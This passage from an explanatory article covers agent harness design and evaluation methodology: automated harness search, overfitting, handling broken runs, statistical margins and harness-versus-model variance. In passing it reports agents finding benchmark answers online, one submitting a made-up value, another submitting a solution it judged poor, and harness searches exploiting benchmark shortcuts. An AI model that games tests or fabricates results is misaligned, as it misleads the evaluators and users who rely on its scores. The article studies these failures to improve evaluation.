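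In a plan-first harness, the model writes a plan and an executor, possibly another model, carries it out. Osmani suggests this for an agent that gets lost in a 40-step task. But the agent may follow a bad plan to the end. METR saw something similar in Claude Code, which prompts the model to keep to-do lists. Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

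Claude Code's main agent runs a simple loop but can hand side tasks to subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, each subagent has its own context window, instructions, tools and permissions, and the main agent receives only the subagent's final message. One built-in subagent, Explore, searches code and can't edit files. In the DeepChem repair, it could read dozens of files about stored data and return just the name of the faulty function. This keeps the main context short, but the main agent doesn't see the evidence behind the answer. It may therefore not notice if the subagent overlooked a second function with the same fault.

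More elaborate patterns don't always score higher. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. But Starace (2026) found in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that changing the pattern could move one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

### The development loop

Teams usually improve a harness in rounds. They run the agent on a set of tasks and read the transcripts of the failures to form a hypothesis about the cause. Then they change one part of the harness and rerun the tasks. They should keep the change only if it also helps on tasks they held back. Guidelines from METR (2024) call for a "dev suite" for trying out changes and a separate test suite for the final score.

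Reading transcripts is necessary because a score doesn't show why an attempt failed. When METR looked at tasks on which Codex and Claude Code did much worse than its own harnesses, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Changing the harness to fix those failures would have wasted time.

The team also has to rerun the tasks that the agent already passed, since a change can break them. Let *p₀* be the share of tasks the agent solved before the change, *r* the share of failures that the change turns into successes, and *q* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Xia and colleagues write the net gain as

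Δ = (1 − *p₀*)*r* − *p₀q*.

Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks and a change to the harness fixes a tenth of the failures. That adds 3 points, but the gain disappears if the change also makes the agent fail 4.3% of the tasks it used to solve. If the agent solves 90% of its tasks, fixing a tenth of the failures adds only 1 point, and failing 1.1% of the tasks it used to solve cancels the gain. Useful changes therefore get harder to find as the agent improves, even if new changes fix the same share of failures as earlier ones.

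### LangChain's 13.7 points

Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, describes how LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, improved its own coding agent. With the model GPT-5.2-Codex and a default harness, the agent scored 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. LangChain recorded every action, had several AI agents analyse the errors in parallel, and had another agent combine their findings into suggestions. A person could review the suggestions, but this was optional. After several changes to the harness, the same model scored 66.5%, equivalent to about 12 more of the 89 tasks. The changes were:

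| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Instructions to plan, build, test and fix | Agents rarely tested their work without prompting |
| A reminder, when the agent tries to finish, to check its work against the task | Agents reread their code, decided it looked fine and stopped |
| A map of nearby folders and a search for installed tools at the start | Agents made mistakes when looking for these themselves |
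| A notice that programs will test the work, with advice to follow file paths exactly and consider unusual inputs | Agents put files where the tests couldn't find them, or checked only ordinary inputs |
| Warnings about the remaining time | Agents are bad at estimating time |
| A suggestion to reconsider after repeated edits to one file | Some agents tried small variations of a broken approach more than ten times |
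| The highest reasoning setting for planning and checking, with a lower one in between | The highest setting throughout caused timeouts |

Trivedy reports separate scores only for the reasoning setting, so it is unclear which changes mattered most. The agent scored 53.9% with the highest setting throughout, 63.6% with the next one down, and 66.5% with the mixture. The mixture's advantage over the lower setting is less than three tasks, and Trivedy says that different ways of dividing the reasoning made little difference, but the gap between the two uniform settings is almost 10 points. Trivedy doesn't say which setting the 52.8% baseline used, so some of the 13.7-point gain may have come from changing the setting.

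Trivedy warns against fitting changes to particular tasks but doesn't mention holding any tasks back, so the same 89 tasks may have both guided the changes and produced the final score. Some changes also suit a benchmark better than ordinary work. Time warnings, for example, are useful mainly because Terminal-Bench has strict time limits, and Trivedy acknowledges that real coding usually doesn't.

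The harness may also suit one model better than others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version, which Trivedy attributes to LangChain not having run the same improvement loop with Claude. The account is good evidence that a harness can limit a model's score on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the new harness would help with other work.

### Harnesses that AI improves

An AI system can run the whole development loop. Lin and colleagues built one called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which GPT-5.4 performs the tasks, analyses the attempts and edits the harness. The first harness has only a shell tool. Its instructions, tools, memory and other parts are separate files, so the system can change or undo one part without touching the rest. Each round goes as follows:

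1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice.
2. From the second round on, the system compares the results with the predictions it made for its last edits, and undoes edits that didn't work.
3. An analysis agent writes a report on each task and an overview of the whole benchmark.
4. An editing agent changes the harness. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

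The editing agent can't change the verifier, the model or the amount of reasoning. These restrictions rule out some obvious ways of raising the score without improving the harness.

After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the best harness scored 77.0%, up from 69.7% for the first. Codex, with the same model, scored 71.9%. But Lin and colleagues selected the best harness by its score on the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits. Even if none of the edits helped, the best of several noisy scores would tend to be higher than the first.

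The system predicted 51.4% of the tasks that an edit fixed, but only 11.1% of those that an edit broke. The parts it added also interfered with one another. Added separately to the original harness, the new memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs around model and tool calls) by 2.2, while the standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to repeated checking, which wasted turns on long tasks.

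### Do the gains carry over?

Lin and colleagues tested the finished harness with other models on Terminal-Bench 2, where it raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. The harness therefore helps models other than GPT-5.4, but it had been developed on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about two more of the 500 tasks than the original harness and used 12% fewer tokens.

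Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran AHE on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, used another 10 to choose a harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a different search method, which developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xia and colleagues developed harnesses on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and tested them on DeepSWE, which draws on none of the same repositories. The results on new tasks were:

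| Search method and test | Original harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| AHE on SWE-bench Verified (Lin and colleagues) | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| AHE on held-back Terminal-Bench tasks, average of three models (Wang and colleagues) | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| *HarnessCompass* on held-back tasks with another model | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| Meta-Harness on DeepSWE (Xia and colleagues) | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| TransHarness on DeepSWE (Xia and colleagues) | 73.2% | 76.4% |

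Wang and colleagues got their flat result from a partial repetition of the original experiment. They made one attempt per task in each round instead of at least two, and allowed five rounds instead of ten. They also switched off a component that collects ideas from public sources, because it could bring in solutions already tuned to the benchmark. With 34 test tasks, each task accounts for almost 3 points, so the test could easily miss a small improvement.

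They also compared AHE with making more attempts. Without access to test results, the original harness scored 68.2% with one attempt per task and 72.3% when the model made five attempts and picked the one it thought best. The harness from AHE scored 67.4%. An improved harness could still be cheaper in the long run, since a team pays for the search once but for extra attempts on every task. But the harness would have to work on new tasks, which they didn't find in this experiment.

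### Where the gains come from

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to separate general improvements from other reasons for a higher score. For each new harness, they made two comparison versions. One was the original harness with as much computing per task as the new one used. The other was the new harness with any shortcuts they had found removed. If *S* is the score on the tasks used for the search, the gain splits into three parts:

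- overfitting = *S*(new) − *S*(new without shortcuts)
- extra computing = *S*(original with more computing) − *S*(original)
- remainder = *S*(new without shortcuts) − *S*(original with more computing)

In one case, a small Qwen model gained 51.4 points on LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, but about 40 of those points disappeared when Ding and colleagues removed the shortcuts. Extra computation accounted for about 6 more. The remaining 6 or so points, equivalent to two of the 35 questions, may reflect a general improvement.

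Across 21 cases with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 cases used LiveMath or ALFWorld, which were both easy to exploit. In the five SWE-bench Verified cases, detected shortcuts explained less than 5% of the gain on average, but two of the new harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

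Some of the shortcuts were extreme. On ALFWorld, the search turned a 66-line harness for a very small model into a 503-line program that solved every search task without calling the model. On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 questions included an option stating that one of the other answers was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was always right, and all three search methods in the study learned to choose it.

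Holding back tasks from the same benchmark didn't expose this problem, because the held-back questions had the same flaw. With one of the new LiveMath harnesses, the model correctly answered all 53 held-back questions that contained the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen a large gain on new questions. A better test uses tasks from another source or changes the benchmark's incidental features. *Bad Genius* (2026) checks whether a harness keeps its gain on altered versions of the same tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for all of them. It also tests the harness on five other benchmarks.

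Xia and colleagues designed TransHarness to avoid copying solutions from the search tasks. The method compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a rule for when to interrupt the agent and what to ask it to re-examine. The agent still has to work out the correction from its current task. Before accepting a rule, the method replays it on old attempts at other tasks. It rejects rules that would interrupt nearly every attempt, or interrupt successful attempts more often than failed ones.

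The new harnesses scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and two benchmarks, with gains of 1.1 to 7.9 points. This consistency is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. For the 3.2-point gain on DeepSWE, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.8. Harnesses built from 25 or 50 tasks scored below the original on DeepSWE, and only those built from 75 or 100 scored above it. When fixed corrections replaced the requests to re-examine the work, the score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below that of the original harness.

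Transfer matters less when the agent can adapt its harness during a single long task. Wang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could change its memory, skills and tools as it played. It wrote tools for jobs such as comparing successive frames. These tools helped because the game kept giving feedback and the agent had time to use what it built. An attempt at a command-line task may end before a new tool becomes useful.

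## From runs to a reported score

Xia and colleagues measured a 3.2-point gain on DeepSWE, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true change could be a loss. To judge such a number, a reader has to know how the evaluator produced it, because several steps in the process can change the score by more than 3 points. The evaluator fixes the configuration, runs the tasks, decides what to do with runs that broke, grades the others, reads the logs, averages the results and estimates the uncertainty.

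Standards for this work are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asks for comments on draft guidelines, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox settings.

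### Two shared pipelines

Many benchmarks come without a standard pipeline, so evaluators have had to write their own. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, estimate that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. They built a common pipeline, HAL, which accepts any agent that offers a single Python function for receiving tasks and returning answers. HAL starts and removes hundreds of virtual machines, enforces time limits, records every model call and tracks token use and cost. They used it to run 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout.

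The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, developed with Meridian Labs, is a more general open-source framework. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that attempts them and a scorer that grades the results. The solver can be one model call or a complete agent such as Claude Code. Inspect supplies sandboxes, limits, error handling and a log viewer, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

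Inspect leaves most settings to the evaluator, so two Inspect scores on the same benchmark may come from runs with different settings. For example, Inspect's model-based fact checker uses the model under test as the grader unless the evaluator chooses another. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) fixes more of these settings, but according to its website, the team has paused adding new models.

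### Fixing the configuration

Before the first run, the evaluator should fix the versions of the model, harness, tasks, container images and verifiers. The model's version is often the hardest to keep constant because the model usually runs on someone else's computers. Together AI, which hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of the model with 4-bit weights and the next to a copy with 8-bit weights. Kapoor and colleagues report encountering both problems.

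The connection to a model can affect its score as much as the model's version does. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one. In Epoch AI's tests, one host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so "low", "medium" and "high" performed the same.

The evaluator also has to set limits on each run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes limits on messages, turns, tokens, time and cost, and some that sound similar work differently. A turn is one reply from the model, but a reply that calls a tool adds at least two messages, so a limit of 30 messages allows at most about 15 such turns. A time limit counts all elapsed time, while a "working limit" excludes time spent waiting for an overloaded model service. When an agent reaches a limit, Inspect grades whatever the agent has produced so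 far, and that work is nearly always incorrect.

### What to do with broken runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 63 and fails 27, and the other ten attempts break because a container dies or the model service stops responding. The score depends on how the evaluator treats those ten:

| Treatment of the ten broken runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 63 / 100 | 63% |
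| Leave them out | 63 / 90 | 70% |
| Run them again, and four pass | 67 / 100 | 67% |
| Run them again, and seven pass | 70 / 100 | 70% |

Leaving out the tasks that broke assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful if, for example, the tasks that need the most memory break most often. Rerunning the tasks that broke is usually best when the machinery was at fault.

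Retrying a crashed attempt is a poor choice when the agent caused the crash, because it gives the agent another chance after one particular kind of failure. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its attempts, fails 20% and crashes its own sandbox in the other 30%. If crashes count as failures, it scores 50%. One retry after each crash raises the score to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%, and retrying until no attempt crashes raises it to 0.5 / 0.7 = 71%, though the agent is no better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* warns of this effect and advises evaluators to check whether retried tasks have significantly different results from the others.

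The evaluator therefore has to find out what failed. Inspect's standard scorers mark an unreadable answer from the tested model as incorrect, but Inspect leaves an attempt out of the average if the grading model's verdict is unreadable. A crash stops the whole evaluation by default, though the evaluator can allow errors on, say, 10% of tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash and one unreadable verdict. Inspect normally reports a score of 1/2. The score can become 1/3 if the crash happened while the agent was working and the evaluator has chosen to grade unfinished work.

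If an agent exceeds the model service's request limit and its harness neither retries nor reports the problem, the pipeline receives an empty or wrong answer and records a failure instead of an error. Epoch AI deliberately counted remaining errors as failures when it compared hosting companies, but for its published benchmark scores it clears all errors first, except in extreme cases. Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 13 times over three runs of the security tasks in Claude Code, and the reported scores include those runs.

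A simple check is to calculate the score twice, counting every broken or missing run first as a failure and then as a success. In the example above, this gives 63% and 73%. OpenAI left out 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which gives a range of 4.6 points. If two agents differ by less than that, the missing tasks could reverse their ranking.

### Reading the logs

Even a run without errors can produce a meaningless score. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models on τ-bench with an agent from the benchmark's official repository. The agent's prompt included worked examples, some of which were test tasks. The researchers found the leak only when they analysed the logs afterwards, and they discarded the results.

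Their analysis used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour described in a rubric. It covered 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench, and people checked a sample of those Docent flagged. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an agent that found the benchmark's page through a web search and read the answer there. Another agent, which was supposed to reproduce a paper's results, failed to process one of the files and submitted a made-up value.

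The logs also showed obstacles outside the agents' control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents met at least one in roughly 40% of failed attempts, but the obstacles may have caused fewer of the failures than that, because an agent can recover from one and then fail for another reason. To measure how many they caused, the evaluator would have to correct each problem and continue the attempt from the same point, which Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford to do.

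Evaluators can use logs to distinguish between failures that get the same score. An agent that gives up on booking a flight scores zero, and so does one that books it with the wrong credit card, but the second failure is much worse for a company choosing an agent.

### The same agent, ten times

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score changes when nothing in the configuration does. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. That makes 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Four of the twelve were:

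| Model and harness | Temperature | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the runs identical, because small rounding differences in the model's calculations can still change a token. For DeepSWE-preview, setting it to 0 also lowered the score by 11 points.

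Once two attempts differ by a token, they can diverge further. In two attempts at the same Django task at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then phrased its next thought differently. In one attempt, it went straight to a particular file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. This pair shows that identical settings can lead to opposite results, though it can't show that the wording caused the failure.

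The 6-point range is the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest of ten runs, so it overstates the usual difference. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, two single runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than about 4 points one time in twenty. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence. The most accurate agents today may vary less than these did. Even if an agent had a 90% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be only 1.3 points.

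Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs nine full runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, and a 5-point improvement takes only two. Repeated runs are often too expensive, and most HAL results come from single runs, without confidence intervals.

### Margins of error

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends treating them as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is

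SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a score of 70% on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) = 0.049, so the margin is ±9.5 points. With 500 tasks it is ±4.0.

Repeating the runs removes only part of this uncertainty. Let *B* be the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, *W* the average variance between attempts at the same task, and *m* the number of runs. Then

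SE = √((*B* + *W* / *m*) / *n*).

Suppose the agent always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average is 70%, *W* is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and *B* is 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16. The margins are:

| Runs of each task | 89 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.5 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10 | ±8.4 points | ±3.6 points |
| Unlimited | ±8.3 points | ±3.5 points |

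If the question is only how well the agent does on these 89 tasks, more runs shrink the margin from ±4.6 points with one run to ±1.5 with ten. The numbers of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend apply to this narrower question. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for evaluation, warns that common analyses conflate different notions of performance. An evaluation report should specify which of the two questions its margin applies to.

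*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that evaluators also report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. In the example it is 0.16 / 0.21, or 76%. A low value means that much of the variation is between attempts at the same task, so repeated runs are more useful.

The simple formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and an agent that understands one Django task may do well on others. Anthropic found that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. The margin of ±4 points for 500 tasks may therefore be too narrow for conclusions about other software projects.

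The formula can give impossible values when a score is near 0% or 100%. For an agent that passes 87 of 89 tasks, the interval would reach 100.8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results, which gives 92.2% to 99.4% here.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Suppose agent A passes 350 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 330, a gap of 4 points. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the margin on the gap is ±5.8 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose both agents pass the same 305 tasks, only A passes another 45, and only B passes another 25. The 430 tasks on which they agree don't favour either agent. The standard error of the gap is then

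√(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)² / 500) / 500 = 0.017,

and the margin shrinks to ±3.3 points, so the gap is statistically significant.

The benefit depends on how strongly the agents' results are correlated. The correlation in this example is 0.68, near the top of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that Anthropic found for frontier models on popular benchmarks. At 0.3, the margin would be ±4.8 points and the gap would no longer be significant. This comparison requires both agents' results on every task, not just their overall scores.

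### One success or every success

With several attempts at each task, an evaluator can report more than the average. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent passed a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

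where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a task with four successes in ten runs, pass@1 is 40%, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45 = 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45 = 13%. The evaluator then averages over all tasks.

The three measures can give very different impressions of the same agent. Bjarnason and colleagues report these values:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
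| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual values are much closer together because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

The right measure depends on how the agent will be used. If a reliable test can pick out a correct program from five attempts, pass@5 describes what the user gets. A customer-service agent has to handle every request correctly the first time, so pass@1 and pass^k are more relevant. Evaluators should also state whether an agent may submit more than once. One of Inspect's examples gives a security agent up to three submissions, and a score under that rule isn't comparable with pass@1.

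### Cost beside the score

Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, so a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass@1 of 34.4% reflect different amounts of spending. Longer reasoning and more turns also raise the cost. If the cost isn't reported, readers can't tell whether one agent scored higher because it is better or because more was spent on running it.

HAL reports dollar cost and token use alongside accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On Online Mind2Web, a web benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another $1,577, although their scores were 2 points apart. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

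A report should give token counts as well as dollar figures so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures for one harness, SWE-Agent, are higher than what they paid because the figures leave out discounts for repeated input. They also don't treat their timings as reliable, since running hundreds of tasks at once causes delays an ordinary user wouldn't experience.

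### What a report must disclose

For another team to repeat an evaluation, the report has to include at least:

- the exact model version, the company hosting it, the dates of the runs, and the reasoning and sampling settings
- the harness version, with its prompts, tools and method of shortening the history
- the benchmark version, the list of tasks attempted, and any changes to them
- the sandbox's processors, memory and network access
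- every limit on time, turns, tokens and cost, and the number of submissions allowed
- the verifier version, including the model and prompt of any model judge
- the number of runs, and how many attempts broke, hit a limit or ended in a refusal
- the rule for retrying, excluding or counting those attempts
- the result of every attempt at every task, the method of averaging, and the margin of error
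- the tokens used and the cost, with the date of the prices
- how the evaluator checked the logs, and what the check found

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* comes fairly close to this. It reports the context length, reasoning setting and disabled tools, averages scores over three runs, and releases its tasks, container images, tests and reference solutions. It also marks one score that came from modified instructions, and discloses that Tencent's model ran on Tencent's service while the others ran on third-party services.

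Even with full disclosure, another team may be unable to repeat the runs, because a company may withdraw or replace the model. Published logs still let others regrade the old attempts and apply a different rule to the broken ones. Kapoor and colleagues released theirs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

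## How far the harness changes measured performance

Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores because they used different harnesses. If harnesses change scores as much as models do, a leaderboard that lists only model names partly ranks the harnesses.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Their "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects an agent's score more than the choice between leading models of similar ability. They exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far better than the rest. They would consider the thesis refuted if an experiment with long tasks and comparable models showed that scores vary more between models than between harnesses.

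### Splitting the variance

Testing the claim properly takes a grid, in which every model runs in every harness. Let *B* be the score of one combination. The variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, then splits into three parts:

Var(*B*) = Var_M(E_H[*B*]) + Var_H(E_M[*B*]) + interaction.

E_H[*B*] is a model's average over all the harnesses, so the first term measures how much the models' averages differ. E_M[*B*] is a harness's average over all the models, so the second term measures how much the harnesses' averages differ. The interaction is the remainder, and it is large when particular models do unusually well or badly in particular harnesses.

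Here is an invented case with two models and two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 56 | 54 | 55 |
| Average | 53 | 57 | 55 |

Both models average 55, so the model part is 0. The harness averages are each 2 points from 55, so the harness part is 2² = 4. From the averages alone, we would expect both models to score 53 in harness 1 and 57 in harness 2. Every actual score is 3 points away from that, so the interaction is 3² = 9 and the total is 13. The choice of model still matters even though the model part is 0, because B leads by 6 points in harness 1 and A leads by 6 in harness 2.

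Whether the harness or the model appears to matter more can depend on where the interaction between them is counted. Zhang and colleagues add it to the harness part when they state their thesis, which here gives 13 for the harness and 0 for the model. They also compare the variance across harnesses for a fixed model with the variance across models in a fixed harness, each averaged over the grid, which here gives 13 and 9. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that the interaction enters both averages equally, so which one is larger depends only on the model and harness parts. Comparing the averages seems fairer, because the interaction is a property of the pairing.

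Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the harness to have large effects. They treat the agent as a control system in which the harness is the controller. The model sees only the text that the harness passes on, so even a better model, which makes fewer mistakes, can't correct a failed command that the harness doesn't report. This explains well how a bad harness can make a good model perform badly, but it is a weaker reason to expect large differences between competent harnesses, since a model that sees an error message can often recover without special recovery features. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how often agents recover, but didn't do so in their own experiment.

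### Evidence for large effects

Some of the largest differences come from public leaderboards. Zhang and colleagues report that the scores of six leading models on SWE-Bench Pro span 4.9 points in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness, and GPT-5 drops from 46% to 12%. These comparisons weren't designed as experiments, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the public data which differences matter.

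Their own experiment is better controlled. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses they had built themselves. The minimal harness resends the whole history, returns raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved one summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones and retries failures. The full one also checks each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The scores, averaged over two runs, were:

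| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The harness accounts for 16.67 squared points of the variance, or 88% of the total, compared with 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction between the two. All three models used fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one, so extra computing doesn't explain the gains.

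But the design favours this result. Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard, which made a small model part likely. They also included a minimal harness that deliberately lacks ordinary features. Without it, the harness part falls from 16.67 to 6.67, which is still far more than the model part. The experiment therefore supports the thesis for models that are almost tied.

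It is much weaker evidence that rankings reverse. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200, and in those cases the models tied in the first of the two runs. The other three depend on leads of 2 to 2.5 points, which may be less reliable than the close agreement between runs suggests. The two runs of each model-harness combination never differ by more than 1 point, but this is probably partly luck. With the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by nearly 4 points.

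Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and reading files, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The three harnesses were ReAct, a plan-first harness, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing the answer. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 55.8% in ReAct and 83.7% in the three-role harness.

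The 28-point gap excludes 43 of the 258 attempts in the three-role harness, which ended because of an error in the connection to Anthropic's service. No ReAct attempts ended this way. Counting the 43 as wrong answers lowers the three-role score to 69.8% and the gap to 14 points. If all 43 had succeeded, the gap would be 31 points.

The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so score differences between ReAct and the others may come from the tools as well as the loop. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, Opus's scores on the harder questions differed by only 1 to 4 points. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 to 26 points higher in the three-role harness than in the plan-first one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower. The arrangement of the loop alone can therefore change scores a great deal, and in opposite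 directions for different models.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, with the broken runs removed, this was true of the Claude models, whose gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three. This may be because a strong model can solve easy questions in almost any harness, so differences appear only on harder ones.

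In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public HAL results for 18 models. They predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This result is about accuracy at a given price. Stronger models usually cost more, so the price term may already account for part of a better model's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that their results are relative to one baseline, HAL's general-purpose harness, in which the model acts only by writing Python. The other harnesses would look even better against a worse baseline. Most of them were designed for a single benchmark and may not work as well elsewhere.

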